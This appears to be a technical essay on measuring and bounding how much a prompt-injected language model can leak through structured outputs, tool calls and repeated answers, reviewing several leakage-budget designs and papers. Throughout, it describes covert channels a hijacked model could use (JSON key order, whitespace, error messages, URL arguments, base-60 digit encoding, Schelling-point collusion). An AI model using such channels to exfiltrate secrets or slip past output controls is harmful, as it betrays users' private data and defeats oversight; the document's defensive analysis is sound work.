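The fixed error message in the mailbox example raises the number of possible outputs from 60 to 61 and the limit from 5.91 to 5.93 bits. If the observer can distinguish a refusal, an answer cut off at the token limit and an answer stopped by a content filter, there are 63 possible outputs and the limit is 5.98 bits. The increase is small as long as each failure produces one fixed message.

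Passing on the text of a failed answer is much worse. A refusal can contain free text, and a cut-off answer can end anywhere, including partway through the note. Code that checks answers can also repeat the rejected text in its error messages. According to Anthropic, when its Java library fails to convert an answer, the error message includes the complete answer. The company warns developers not to log this message if the answer may contain sensitive data. A hijacked model could cause such an error on purpose and write the secret in the rejected answer. If the message were logged, anyone who can read the log would see the secret.

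Retrying can help, since the observer sees only the answer that passes. Google Cloud recommends a checker with retries when a developer can't define a schema in advance. But if the observer can see the number of attempts, for instance on a bill, that number is another output. With up to three attempts, the 60 answers become 180 combinations of answer and attempt number, or 7.5 bits, not counting the case where all three fail.

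### Formatting and probabilities

JSON can represent the same data in many ways. An object with five keys can list them in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders. An observer who sees the raw text could therefore learn up to 6.9 bits from the order alone, more than the 5.9 bits in the three fields of the example.

Anthropic and OpenAI fix the order of fields, although Anthropic moves optional fields to the end. Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* announces "better adherence to property ordering" but does not guarantee the order. The *Structured Outputs Guide* for gemini_ex, an independent software library, says that Gemini 2.5 and later models keep the schema's order automatically, while 2.0 models need explicit instructions.

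JSON allows any number of spaces, tabs, line feeds and carriage returns between its elements. Each of these characters can carry 2 bits without changing the data, so a hundred could carry 200 bits. OpenAI warns that in its older JSON mode, which guarantees valid JSON but no particular schema, the model may write whitespace until it reaches the token limit if it isn't instructed to produce JSON.

JSON also allows several spellings of the same number or letter. The number 5 can appear as 5, 5.0 or 5e0. A letter in a string can appear as itself or as a numeric code, so the six-letter word "travel" has at least 64 spellings. A strict grammar may rule out some of these, but a developer who counts only the data would have to check which spellings it allows.

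Software faults can add outputs that the documentation doesn't mention. In unverified reports on OpenAI's developer forum in 2026, users said that a JSON answer sometimes appeared twice, separated by a line break, and that stray text appeared at the end of string values. Code that expects exactly one JSON object would reject the doubled answer but accept stray text inside an unrestricted string, because the string is still valid.

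Some services return probabilities with the answer. The small vendor SubQ mentions an interface in its *Structured outputs* guide that gives yes/no answers, choices and scores with probabilities. If a service reported the probability of each of the six labels to the nearest hundredth, with the six adding up to 1, there would be about 97 million possible sets of probabilities, or 26.5 bits, compared with 2.58 bits for the label alone. A planted email probably couldn't control all six numbers that precisely, but the bound must cover that case. A developer can avoid the problem by not passing the probabilities on.

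### Parsing the answer and writing it again

Ordinary code can remove the formatting freedom by re-serialising the model's answer, which means reading the data from it and writing that data out in one fixed way. However, Python's standard JSON library keeps keys in the order it read them, so all 120 orders remain possible unless the developer asks for sorted keys. The library also writes 5.0 and 5 differently, and a check that the priority is between 1 and 5 accepts both because Python treats them as equal.

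A safer program never copies anything from the model's answer. It looks up each value in its own list and sends a number that stands for the combination:

```
parse the raw answer
reply today:  u = 0 or 1
label:        k = 0 to 5, ignoring capitalisation
priority:     p = 0 to 4
if parsing or any lookup fails, send 60
otherwise send 30·u + 5·k + p
```

Valid answers are numbered 0 to 59, and every failure is numbered 60. The receiving program converts the number back into fields. The observer sees one of 61 values, however the model arranged its answer. The conversion cannot reveal anything new, because later processing never increases a leak.

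The same approach can reduce the model's choices in the data itself. In the array of up to three labels, the model can choose the order and repeat a label, which gives 259 outputs. If the receiving program needs only the set of labels, the code can sort them and drop repeats. That leaves 42 outputs, or 5.4 bits instead of 8.

Rewriting does little to limit leaks through the 40-character note. The rewriting code can reject unusual characters, but it has to pass on the remaining text, so a hijacked model can hide a message in its choice of words or write the login code directly in the note.

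### A filter for tool calls

Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, applies the same kind of count to an agent's tool calls. A skill is a package of instructions and scripts that an agent can load. Each skill lists the capabilities it may use, such as reading files or connecting to the network. To use a tool, the model writes a message, called an envelope, that names an operation and its arguments. Metere treats the model as an adversary that may write any envelope.

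A fixed filter stands between the model and the tools. If D is the skill's list of declared capabilities and cap(y) is the capability that envelope y requests, the filter π produces

```
π(y) = cap(y)   if cap(y) is in D
       ⊥        otherwise
```

The symbol ⊥ means that the filter denied the request. The derivation then takes two steps:

```
I(world; π(Y)) ≤ I(world; Y)
I(world; π(Y)) ≤ log2(|D| + 1)
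```

Here "world" stands for whatever the model's envelope might reveal. The first line is the data-processing inequality, the rule that later processing never increases a leak. It applies because the filter's result depends only on the envelope. The second line is the counting bound for a filter with |D| + 1 possible results.

The extra 1 counts the denial. Even a skill with a single declared capability can leak up to 1 bit to an observer who can tell a denial from a permitted request, because a hijacked model can request a forbidden capability on purpose. Metere's figure applies to each envelope sent, so if the observer can also see whether the model sent an envelope at all, silence counts as a further output.

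For a series of K envelopes, the filter can produce (|D| + 1)^K sequences. Metere considers up to 10 capabilities and 8 envelopes, which gives 11^8, or about 214 million. He points out that a computer can check all of them, which helps prove that a skill stays within its declared capabilities. But for an observer who sees the whole sequence, 214 million possibilities amount to 27.7 bits, more than enough for the login code.

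Metere says the cap of log2(|D| + 1) bits also bounds the disclosure of sensitive information through tool calls. That is true only for an observer who sees only the capability names. Envelopes also contain arguments, and the filter checks only the capability. In Metere's example, a skill may fetch pages from any address under example.com. A hijacked model could put the login code in the address, and whoever runs the site would receive it in one permitted call. A complete count would add up the arguments allowed for each capability and add 1 for the denial. Five fixed addresses and three fixed files, for example, would give nine possible outputs, or 3.2 bits.

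Metere acknowledges that the guarantee does not cover side channels or messages to the user. His paper is a single-author preprint about his own company's software, but the cap follows from a standard theorem and a simple count.

### Counting the outputs of complicated formats

Multiplying the number of values each field allows overstates the number of possible outputs when the fields depend on each other. Suppose the service proposes a meeting with a start hour and an end hour, each from 0 to 23, and the checking code rejects any meeting that does not end after it starts. Multiplying gives 576 pairs, but only 276 pass the check, so the output can carry at most 8.1 bits instead of 9.2.

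A program can count the strings that match a text pattern without listing them. It converts the pattern into a set of states, with rules for how each character leads from one state to the next. It then counts the one-character strings that lead to each state, uses those counts to do the same for two-character strings, and continues up to the maximum length. The answer is the number of strings that end in an accepting state. The rules must allow only one path for each string, or the program would count some strings more than once.

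More complicated checks require model counting, where "model" means a solution of a logical formula, not a language model. The analyst writes the checking code as a formula that relates its inputs to its outputs, and a solver counts the distinct outputs that satisfy the formula for at least one input. In the meeting example, the formula is 0 ≤ start < end ≤ 23, which has 276 solutions.

Researchers developed these methods to measure how much ordinary programs leak. *Studying Maximum Information Leakage Using Karush–Kuhn–Tucker Conditions* (Chen and Malacaria, 2009) derives the largest mutual information for a deterministic program from the conditions that hold at a maximum. With no restriction on the prior, these conditions require all outputs to be equally likely, so the maximum is log2 |Y|.

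Their method also covers cases where the analyst knows part of the prior, for example that a password is much more likely to be a dictionary word than a random string. Suppose the mail model always gives the same mailbox the same label, and at most 1% of mailboxes get the label "family". The mutual information between mailbox and label is then at most 2.38 bits instead of 2.58. A prompt injection could undo this reduction by making the model return "family" for other mailboxes.

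Counting a program's possible outputs exactly can be slow. Phan (2015), in *Model Counting Modulo Theories*, describes an earlier method that tested whether a program had more than N outputs by combining N + 1 copies of it in one formula, which quickly became unmanageable. Phan's method instead counts solutions with a solver that handles arithmetic and other data types as well as true-or-false logic. It cut the analysis time for some Linux kernel programs from hours to seconds.

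Faster methods give only an upper limit, which can be very loose. One that Phan describes looks at the output's bits two at a time and counts the outputs consistent with every pair. For example, if a three-bit output always contains an even number of ones, only 000, 011, 101 and 110 are possible. But any two of the bits can take all four combinations of values, so checking pairs rules out none of the eight three-bit strings and gives a limit of 3 bits, when the true limit is 2.

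A language model is far too large for this kind of analysis, so the analyst counts only what the code after it can produce.

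## Repeated questions and running leakage budgets

A mail service that reports the most urgent message every hour gives an observer a series of answers about the same mailbox. The bound for one answer also covers the series, because k answers together make up one long output, called a transcript. If each answer can take |Y| values, there are at most |Y|^k transcripts, so

```
V(X | k answers)     ≤ |Y|^k · V(X)
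min-entropy leakage  ≤ k · log2 |Y|
```

The bits add up from answer to answer, while the observer's chance of guessing the secret multiplies. The total cannot exceed the min-entropy of the secret, since no chance exceeds 1. For a random six-digit code that ceiling is 19.9 bits, and the observer's chance of guessing the code is at most:

| Answers seen | Yes or no | Six labels | 60 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
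| 1 | 0.0002% | 0.0006% | 0.006% |
| 2 | 0.0004% | 0.0036% | 0.36% |
| 3 | 0.0008% | 0.02% | 21.6% |
| 4 | 0.0016% | 0.13% | 100% |
| 7 | 0.013% | 28% | 100% |
| 8 | 0.026% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A hijacked model can reveal the whole code in four answers from the 60-output schema by writing it as a four-digit number in base 60 and sending one digit per answer. If the bank allows three tries, three answers give an observer up to a 65% chance of guessing the code. When answers use different schemas, their output counts still multiply, so one answer with 60 possible outputs and two yes/no answers allow 60 × 2 × 2 = 240 transcripts.

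A running leakage budget adds up only answers that depend on the same secret. If login codes expire after ten minutes and the bank draws each one independently, an answer from this morning reveals nothing about the current code. An account number may stay the same for years, so every answer that depends on it over those years counts toward the same budget.

### Choosing each question after seeing the last answer

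The bound also holds for an adaptive observer, who uses earlier answers to choose the next question. The possible conversations form a tree in which each answer leads to one of |Y| branches, so after k answers the tree has at most |Y|^k endpoints, whatever questions the observer asks. If the observer chooses questions at random, the bound holds for every outcome of the random choices, and therefore also on average.

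Adaptive questions can still bring an observer much closer to the bound. Suppose an honest model will reveal only whether the code is above a number the observer names. The observer can find the code in 20 questions by halving the remaining range each time, since 2^20 is slightly more than a million. An observer who must choose all 20 numbers in advance only divides the range into 21 intervals, which gives a 21 in a million chance of guessing the code. A fixed list that identified every code would need 999,999 numbers.

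A hijacked model will answer any question, so the observer can ask for each of the code's 20 binary digits in turn, and a fixed list of questions works as well as an adaptive one. If the secret doesn't change, one planted email might be enough to leak it, by telling the model to signal a different part each day. A limit on the number of answers is therefore still needed even when outsiders can't write the questions.

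### Why random noise averages out

When code outside the model flips a yes/no answer with probability 0.4, an observer who starts with even odds is right only 60% of the time after one answer. But if the code makes a new, independent flip on every run, the observer can ask the same question repeatedly and take the majority answer:

| Runs | Chance that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
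| 11 | 25% |
| 51 | 7% |
| 101 | 2% |

In 101 runs, the true answer comes up about 61 times on average, with a standard deviation of about 5. The majority is wrong only if the true answer comes up 50 times or fewer, about two standard deviations below the average.

The bound for noisy channels also multiplies over repeated answers. Each flipped answer can raise the observer's chance by a factor of at most 1.2, so k answers can raise it by at most 1.2^k. This factor exceeds 2 from the fourth answer on, so the bound no longer limits an observer who started with even odds.

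If the service stores the flipped answer and repeats it whenever someone asks again, the observer can't average out the flips and stays at 60%. The service must also recognise the same question in different words, because otherwise "Is the first digit below 5?" and "Is the first digit 5 or more?" would get separate flips.

Repeating the question also averages out the randomness in the model's own sampling, but it reveals only the answer the model gives most often. If the model misreads the mailbox in the same way on most runs, the majority answer will be wrong however many runs the observer collects.

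### A claimed minimum number of queries

The counting bound limits what an attacker can learn from a given number of answers. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, turn the question around and ask how many queries an attacker needs. Let T be the property the attacker wants to learn, Z everything the attacker sees after one query, and ε the probability of error that the attacker will tolerate. They claim that the number of queries N satisfies

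```
N ≥ log2(1/ε) / I(Z;T)
```

where I(Z;T) is the mutual information in bits for the most informative query. At half a bit per query and a 1% error, the minimum would be 14 queries.

A simple case contradicts this. Suppose T is a fair coin toss and each reply states the result exactly. A single query then gives one bit and leaves no error. But the formula gives a minimum of 10 queries for an error of one in a thousand, and the minimum grows without limit as the error approaches zero.

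The mistake is in the last step of the proof. Fano's inequality limits how much uncertainty about T can remain when the attacker is usually right. If h(ε) is the most uncertainty that an error of ε allows, the argument runs:

```
N · I ≥ H(T) − h(ε)      follows from Fano's inequality
h(ε) < log2(1/ε)         true for small ε
N · I ≥ log2(1/ε)        does not follow
```

As ε approaches zero, so does h(ε), so the minimum from the first line approaches H(T)/I. For the coin, that is one query, which is correct.

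For a secret with K equally likely values, Kaneko and Baldwin also derive a sound minimum of ((1−ε)·log2 K − 1)/I for the number of answers needed. They simplify it to log2(1/ε)/I when K is large enough for (1−ε)·log2 K − 1 to be at least log2(1/ε). A one-bit secret never meets that condition. A six-digit code meets it for an error of 1%, but not for errors below about two in a million. If each answer is one of six labels, it carries at most 2.58 bits, and the full expression gives a minimum of eight answers for the code at 1% error, the same as the counting bound. The simplified formula gives three, which is correct but much weaker.

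Noise is another reason the number of queries grows with log(1/ε). Kaneko and Baldwin also argue that an attacker can succeed with about as many queries as their formula gives. Their proof assumes that every output has nonzero probability for every value of T, so no reply rules out any value completely, and each further reply only reduces the error. The growth with log(1/ε) is right under this assumption, but the formula doesn't give a guaranteed minimum. For example, an answer flipped with probability 0.4 carries 0.029 bit. The formula then gives about 194 queries for a 2% error, but a majority vote needs only 101. The assumption fails for a service that always picks the most probable token, because each secret then produces one fixed answer.

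One version of the paper says that every query draws a new, independent pair of Z and T, but the version in the NeurIPS proceedings omits this sentence. This assumption would fit an attacker who repeatedly tries to make something happen, but not one inferring a fixed secret. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all N attempts fail with probability (1−p)^N, and the N needed to reduce this probability to ε again grows with log(1/ε).

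### The measured query counts

The experiments don't depend on the proof. Kaneko and Baldwin tested seven models: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three sizes of OLMo 2 and two versions of Llama 4. They studied three kinds of attack: extracting a developer's hidden instructions (system-prompt leakage), getting harmful content that the model should refuse to write (jailbreaking), and recovering articles that the researchers had made the model forget (relearning).

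Two of the attack methods adapt to the model's replies. GCG changes a string of tokens at the end of the prompt, one position at a time, and PAIR has a second model rewrite a request that the target refused. A third method only paraphrases the request and ignores the replies. Each attack stopped after 2,000 queries. Extracted text counted as a success if it scored at least 0.80 on a standard measure of overlap with the original, and a jailbreak counted if OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged the reply as harmful.

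When attackers could see only the answer, they needed about a thousand queries. Adding logits, the model's scores for each token, cut this to about a hundred, and showing the model's written reasoning cut it to a few dozen. Making the output less random, for example by lowering the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 0.3, reduced the measured leakage and raised the number of queries needed.

Kaneko and Baldwin then plotted the number of queries against the estimated bits per query, both on logarithmic scales. A slope of −1 means that doubling the bits halves the queries. The average slopes for the seven models lay between −1.03 and −0.97 for the adaptive attacks, and between −0.32 and 0.26 for paraphrasing. The researchers describe all seven adaptive slopes as statistically indistinguishable from −1. One of the regressions for DeepSeek-R1 had a p-value of 0.039, below the usual threshold of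 0.05, but one such result among so many regressions is unsurprising.

The slopes are weaker evidence for the formula than they look. In the jailbreak tests, the attacker sees the reply, and the classifier computes success from that same reply. The true mutual information between the reply and the success label therefore equals the label's entropy, which is low when successes are rare. Rare success also means many queries, so an inverse relation between mutual information and the number of queries could appear even if the attacker inferred nothing from the replies.

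The practical finding about logits and reasoning seems more reliable, since the query counts come from running the attacks. But it concerns attackers who see free text, not observers who see only a label from a fixed list.

### Charging for bytes

The simplest leakage budget is a cap on the number of answers. To keep the chance of guessing a six-digit code below one in a thousand, a service could allow nine yes/no answers, three answers from six labels, or one answer from the 60-output schema. The designer needs to know only the number of possible outputs and how hard the secret is to guess. But this budget counts an honest answer of "security" the same as one that reveals a digit of the code, so ordinary use exhausts it quickly. A single free-text answer exceeds it. Several designs from 2026 base the budget on something other than the number of answers.

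*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes software for running agents and a planned extension, not yet built, that would track how much data an agent could have leaked. Each piece of stored data carries a label for its kind, such as payroll. For each kind, a ledger would keep running totals of the bytes an agent has read and the bytes it has sent while holding data of that kind. The leak is at most the smaller of the two totals.

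What the agent sends depends on the payroll file only through the bytes it has read, so it can't leak more than that number of bytes. It also can't leak more bytes than it sends. Because an agent could hide payroll data in any part of a message, the full length of every message counts against the leakage budget for each kind of data the agent holds.

Suppose an agent reads 64 bytes of private data and sends two requests of 50 bytes each. It has leaked at most 64 bytes, the smaller of the 64 it read and the 100 it sent. Taking the minimum for each request separately and adding the results would give a bound of 50 + 50 = 100 bytes, more than the agent read.

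This ledger works well for large secrets, because it can show that an agent sent out at most a few hundred bytes of a mailbox. It does not protect a six-digit code, because the code is six bytes of text and the ledger allows all six to leave once the agent has read them.

For tighter control, Eisenach and colleagues propose having an agent with network access but no private data prepare a menu of options. An agent with the private data but no network access then picks one. Leakage adds up across picks as it does across any other answers. After two picks from 256 options, the chance of guessing the code is at most 6.6%, but three picks can reveal it with certainty. Eisenach and colleagues also use a menu for incoming information. A quarantined model that reads an untrusted web page may return only yes, no or unclear, so the page can pass at most 1.58 bits of influence to the agent per call.

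The byte count is valid only if the ledger covers every path by which data enters or leaves. The design counts data from an unrecognised source under the most restrictive label. Eisenach and colleagues point out that the varying lengths and timing of messages between two agents also carry information, so a complete count requires fixing these or including them.

### Charging for changes in probability

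*Answer-Only Disclosure* (Yuan, Du and colleagues, 2026) sets a leakage budget for free text. The observer is the company that runs a large cloud model. The user's device holds a private document and runs a small model. The cloud model receives only what the user has approved, such as the question, and suggests each next token along with its probabilities. The device shifts those probabilities towards what the document supports, draws the token itself, and sends back only the answer so far.

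A ledger on the device charges each token for the size of the shift. If p(z) is the reference probability of token z, built from the cloud's reply alone, and μ(z) is the probability the device uses instead, then

```
charge = Σ_z μ(z) · ln( μ(z) / p(z) )
```

The budget is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. If the reference gives a digit a probability of 0.1 and the device makes that digit certain, this uses ln 10, or 2.3 nats, of the budget. Six such digits use 13.8 nats, the full entropy of the code. Once an answer has used up its budget, the device draws the remaining tokens from the reference.

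Yuan and colleagues prove that a budget of β nats limits the mutual information between the document and everything the cloud sees to β. They also derive a limit on guessing. If the secret is equally likely to be any of m values, the cloud's chance x of guessing it satisfies

```
x · ln(x·m) + (1−x) · ln( (1−x) / (1−1/m) ) ≤ β
```

For a six-digit code and a budget of 4 nats, x, the chance of guessing the code, is at most 34%. The 60-output schema carries about the same amount of information, 5.9 bits or 4.1 nats, but limits that chance to 0.006%. The limits differ because the budget restricts only the average number of nats leaked, so it allows a process that reveals the whole code a third of the time and nothing otherwise. Smith rejected mutual information because of the same weakness. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would require a budget of 0.006 nats.

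Leakage budgets add up across answers about the same document. Two answers at 4 nats each cap the observer's chance of guessing the code at about 63%, and three cap it at about 89%. Four answers allow 16 nats, which is more than the code contains, so the bound no longer limits the chance of a correct guess.

The method did better in tests than these limits suggest. Yuan and colleagues hid random six-digit codes in 96 documents and asked for the code in 48 of them. With no budget limit, the code appeared in 46 of 48 answers. With a budget of 4 or 16 nats, it never appeared, although the theorem gives no guarantee at 16 nats. They also tested an existing technique in which the small model drafts text and the cloud model checks it. That technique never put the code in an answer, but in 5 of 48 sessions it sent the code to the cloud in rejected drafts.

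The budget greatly reduces accuracy. On mathematics problems whose numbers the cloud could not see, a small model alone solved 41%. With the cloud's help and no budget limit, it solved 83%, and each answer was counted as leaking 72 nats on average. With a budget of 16 nats, it solved 2%, no better than the cloud model working without the numbers. When the cloud instead wrote a program that the device ran on the private numbers, the system solved 69% and disclosed nothing beyond the approved view.

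The guarantee holds even if the cloud is dishonest, because the device enforces the budget. The limit on guessing assumes that the secret is uniformly random given what the user approved, so a password the user chose would need a different calculation. The proof does not cover leakage through timing.

### Charging for what an observer could infer

*OCELOT* (Xie and Li, 2026) counts any improvement in an observer's beliefs against a leakage budget. The software runs on the user's machine and checks each message before an agent sends it. A local language model labels the personal data in the message and proposes less detailed versions. A fixed program checks the labels, assigns each version a leakage value in bits of min-entropy, and releases the least revealing version that still serves the task. It refuses to release a message if the total leakage across all releases would exceed the budget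 B.

Xie and Li prove that the recorded leakage estimates never total more than B, even if an attacker hijacks the labelling model, because the program assigns the highest rate to any data without a verified label. None of their 22,585 test runs exceeded the budget, but that confirms only the arithmetic. Protecting the secret also requires each estimate to be at least as large as what the observer actually learns. The estimates come from experiments with test attackers, and an attacker with better background knowledge could infer more than those attackers did.

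If the amounts deducted from the budget are right, the result is stronger than the counting bound in one respect, because it limits the observer's best guess after every transcript and not just on average. A yes/no answer that confirms one code leaks at most one bit on average, but an observer who sees "yes" has gained all 19.9 bits. A budget that holds for every transcript has to account for that case, which requires knowing what the message means as well as how many messages were possible.

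Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *MNC*, also charge for estimated risk. A developer writes a short list of possible messages for each task. For a meeting, the list might run from a full account of why someone is busy to a single free time. The software sends the least risky message that is sufficient for the task. In the version with a running budget, the charge for message d after a history H is the rise in estimated risk r, or zero if the risk falls:

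```
charge = max( 0, r(H with d) − r(H) )
```

Each charge must stay below its own limit, and the total must stay below B. Because a fall in risk does not reduce the total, the estimated risk cannot rise more than B above its starting value. When no message fits the budget, the software passes the private calculation to a trusted program, asks the user, or declines.

Xu and colleagues varied B from 0.1 to 2.0 to study the trade-off between privacy and usefulness. They report that accounting for the history reduced cumulative leakage across repeated scheduling requests. They measured leakage as the extra accuracy that the best of five attackers gained from an agent's internal messages. The budget is therefore only as reliable as the risk estimate, and they limit their privacy claims to the attackers they tested.

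### Observers who pool their answers or start again

A limit per account protects a secret only if the account holders don't share their answers. If two accounts each receive two answers from the 60-output schema, either observer alone has at most a 0.36% chance of guessing the code, but together they have four answers and can know it for certain. One person with two accounts can do the same. If the count resets with each new session, an observer can get more answers by opening another session.

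A system therefore has to keep a running total for each secret, and the newer designs do this to different degrees. L3M's planned ledger passes labels along with messages, so an agent can't lose its payroll label by handing the data to another agent. Yuan and colleagues advise keeping one ledger per document. But if two documents contain the same account number, each ledger would allow its full budget for that number. Two cloud companies that compared answers would also need a shared ledger.

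Xie and Li assume that recipients collude, and count everything an agent sends during a task against one leakage budget. But they set the budget per task, so an observer who sees messages from ten tasks involving the same secret could learn up to ten times the budgeted amount. Xu and colleagues' software attaches rules to each message about who may receive it, how long it lasts and whether anyone may store it. This stops agents inside the system from passing messages on, but two outside recipients can still compare the messages they receive.

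If all observers share one leakage budget for each secret, a single hostile observer can use it up and leave nothing for legitimate users. The service could then easily change the secret if it is a login code, but not if it is a medical history.

Refusals can also leak information if the charge depends on the data, because the timing of the refusal then depends on the data too. With a simple cap on answers, the service refuses after a fixed number of questions, so the refusal reveals nothing about the secret. The proof by Yuan and colleagues covers data-dependent refusals because the ledger limits the total charge along every possible answer, including those where the budget runs out early. Xu and colleagues instead let one of their five attackers see when the budget ran out.

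## Why a few bits can still do great harm

A limit on bits restricts how much an observer can learn, but people who protect data usually want to limit harm. In a June 2026 note, Schroeder de Witt argues that a tiny leak can still do the worst possible damage if the sender can choose what to leak.

He starts from Lampson's setting, in which the owner of a service sees only the customer's bill. Nothing makes an ordinary program leak one part of the data rather than another, so a few leaked bits would probably be harmless fragments. But if the service and its owner can both reason, they can use those bits for whatever would hurt the customer most, such as whether she is likely to default on a loan or has a particular diagnosis. One bit is enough for a yes/no fact, and the fact need not appear in the record. One of his examples is a credit score, which summarizes many entries.

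The two parties must also agree on which fact the bit describes. Suppose the record answers 20 yes/no questions. Without an agreement, the owner would learn very little from a bare "yes", and the service would need another 4.3 bits to name the question. Schroeder de Witt's solution is a Schelling point, a choice that people make without consulting each other because each expects the other to find it obvious. If one fact is plainly the most damaging, both parties choose it and the bill has to carry only the answer. He reports no experiments, but cites studies in which language models converged on conventions in coordination games.

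An attacker who can plant an email doesn't need a Schelling point, because they can put the question in the email. For example, they might instruct the model to return "security" if the mailbox's owner is ill and "other" if not. An observer who is allowed to write the question can ask about the illness directly, without hijacking the model.

### Three conditions

According to Schroeder de Witt, a limit on bits supports a conclusion about harm only if the designer also shows at least one of these things:

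- The sender is not strategic, so it doesn't select information for the damage it would do.
- The sender and receiver lack the shared knowledge they would need to settle on a harmful fact.
- The remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most harmful fact available to them.

The designer of a model that reads untrusted mail can't assume that the motive or the shared question will be absent, since a prompt injection can supply both.

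Whether the capacity condition holds depends on the secret. If an attacker needs most of a long document to do any harm, an ordinary output limit is enough. A yes/no fact has an entropy of at most one bit, so a truthful yes/no answer can always reveal it in full. If the fact is whether a person has an illness that affects 1% of people, its entropy is only 0.08 bit, and the designer would have to reduce the capacity below that to meet the condition.

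A harmful fact may still be unsafe when the channel's capacity is below the fact's entropy. Suppose the fact is the answer to a yes/no question, with both answers equally likely, and code outside the model flips the model's answer with probability 0.1. The Shannon capacity is 0.53 bit, well below the fact's one bit of entropy, yet an observer who sees the answer is right 90% of the time. Schroeder de Witt presents his conditions as requirements and does not claim that meeting one guarantees safety. Elsewhere in the note he sets a stricter requirement, that the channel carry almost no information about the harmful fact, which is the better rule for a designer to follow.

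### A key and a fact

Schroeder de Witt accepts that the classical limits on leakage remain true, and says that researchers in quantitative information flow already knew that leakage and harm can diverge. His complaint is that their models fix the attacker's aim in advance, whereas strategic agents choose it. This choice does not defeat the capacity theorem, which covers every non-negative gain function and therefore whichever one the agents pick. But the theorem limits only the factor by which an observer's prospects improve, and the effect of doubling a chance depends on how large it was:

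| What the observer wants to know | Chance before | Limit after one yes/no answer | Limit after ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random 40-bit key | 1 in 1.1 trillion | 1 in 550 billion | 1 in 1.1 billion |
| A random six-digit code | 1 in a million | 2 in a million | 0.1% |
| Which of 20 employees made a complaint | 5% | 10% | 100% |
| A fact that stands at even odds | 50% | 100% | 100% |

One answer leaks at most one bit in every row. One bit is enough to reveal the even-odds fact completely, but it leaves 39 bits of the key unknown. Counting outputs therefore protects secrets that are hard to guess, such as keys and long passwords, but not single facts.

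A slightly larger schema can reveal several facts at once. One of six labels can encode the answers to two independent yes/no questions, which have four possible combinations. One of 60 outputs can encode the answers to five, which have 32 combinations. A single output from the 60-output schema barely helps an observer guess the login code, but it could reveal five separate facts about the mailbox's owner: whether they are ill, pregnant, in debt, looking for a new job, or planning a divorce.

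### A rare illness and the single worst output

Suppose that 1% of people have a certain illness, and that a hijacked model truthfully signals whether each person has it. An observer who guesses that everyone is healthy is already right 99% of the time, so seeing the signals raises vulnerability, the probability of a correct guess, only from 0.99 to 1. The min-entropy leakage is 0.014 bit per person and the mutual information is 0.08 bit. Both figures are close to zero, even though in a town of 10,000 people the signals identify all 100 who are ill and raise the observer's belief that each of them is ill from 1% to 100%.

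The averages hide this because 99 people in 100 get a "no", which only confirms what the observer already expected. Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2022), in *Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, measure each output separately. If P(x) is the probability of secret x before the output and P(x|y) its probability once the observer has seen y, then

```
factor(y)  = max_x P(x|y) / P(x)
leakage(y) = log2 factor(y)
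```

This factor is provably the most by which output y can raise the observer's chance of correctly guessing anything connected with the secret. For the illness, "yes" has a factor of 100, or 6.6 bits, and "no" has a factor of 1.01, or about 0.015 bit.

A one-bit answer can leak 6.6 bits without violating the counting bound because very revealing outputs must be rare. By Bayes' rule, P(x|y)/P(x) equals C(x,y)/p(y), where p(y) is the overall probability of the output. Since C(x,y) is at most 1, this factor is at most 1/p(y). In the illness example, the average of the two factors, weighted by the probability of each output, is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 1.01 = 2, which is the one-bit limit. An output can multiply the probability of any x by 1,000 or more only if p(y) is at most 1/1,000, so with a schema of 60 outputs, at most 6% of answers can do this.

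Whether such rare answers are acceptable depends on the application. Saeidian and colleagues think an average may be too weak for healthcare, and they define several guarantees for designers to choose from. The strictest limits the leakage from every output. A looser one lets outputs exceed the limit with some small probability, but later processing can make it fail. For example, the limit might be a factor of 20, with exceptions allowed in at most 1% of answers. The truthful signal meets this guarantee, since only "yes" exceeds the limit. If code outside the model then changes 1% of the "no" answers to "yes", about 2% of answers are "yes", each with a factor of 50. The guarantee now fails, even though the people who are ill are harder to identify. Saeidian and colleagues also define a version that still holds after later processing.

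A designer who wants one figure for the whole channel can take the largest factor by which any output multiplies the observer's belief. Issa and colleagues called the logarithm of this factor maximal realizable leakage. *A Variational Formula for Infinity-Rényi Divergence with Applications to Information Leakage* (Kurri, Kosut and Sankar, 2022) shows that many different ways of rewarding a guess give the same figure. For the illness it is 6.6 bits, but in general, restricting the number of possible outputs does not limit it. If the illness affected one person in a million, a "yes" would multiply the observer's belief by a million.

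Zarrabian and Sadeghi (2024), in *An Extension of the Adversarial Threat Model in Quantitative Information Flow*, give the formula for the worst case over all priors, which is the largest ratio between two entries in the same column of the channel table. For a truthful yes/no answer the ratio is 1 divided by 0, so the worst case is infinite. Noise added outside the model makes it finite:

| Share of answers flipped | Largest factor for any prior | Belief in the illness after "yes" |
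|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | 100% |
| 1% | 99 | 50% |
| 10% | 9 | 8.3% |
| 40% | 1.5 | 1.5% |

Flipping 40% of the answers protects people who are ill, but it also makes the answers nearly useless to anyone with a legitimate need for them. If the code decides anew whether to flip the answer each time, an observer can remove the protection by repeating the question.

Comparing the observer's accuracy before and after a single answer can also wrongly suggest that the observer has lost information. With 1% of answers flipped, the observer's best guess is right 99% of the time beforehand and only about 50% of the time after a "yes". *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (Soares, Alvim and Fernandes, 2025) describes a similar case. A secret is 00 with probability 7/8, and 10 or 11 with probability 1/16 each. When an output rules out 00, the observer learns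 that the first digit is 1, but the Shannon entropy of the secret rises from 0.67 to 1 bit.

Soares and colleagues attribute the problem to simple subtraction, which judges the old guess by the old probabilities and the new guess by the new ones. They instead judge both guesses by the best information available after the run. By that standard, the old guess of 00 is never right and the new guess is right half the time, so the observer has gained. This matters for software that monitors a running system and stops it when too much has leaked, because simple subtraction could record a serious leak as negative.

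### When a wrong guess costs something

Someone who wants to publish the names of people with the illness might score 1 for each correct name and 0 for each wrong one. They can then name everybody and score 0.01 per person on average. The truthful signal leaks nothing under this gain function, because everyone it identifies has already been named.

False accusations usually do have a cost, such as a libel claim. Suppose a wrong name costs as much as a right one earns, and that staying silent earns nothing. The publisher's expected gain per person is then

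```
before the answer:   name the person    0.01·1 − 0.99·1 = −0.98
                     stay silent        0
                     best choice        0

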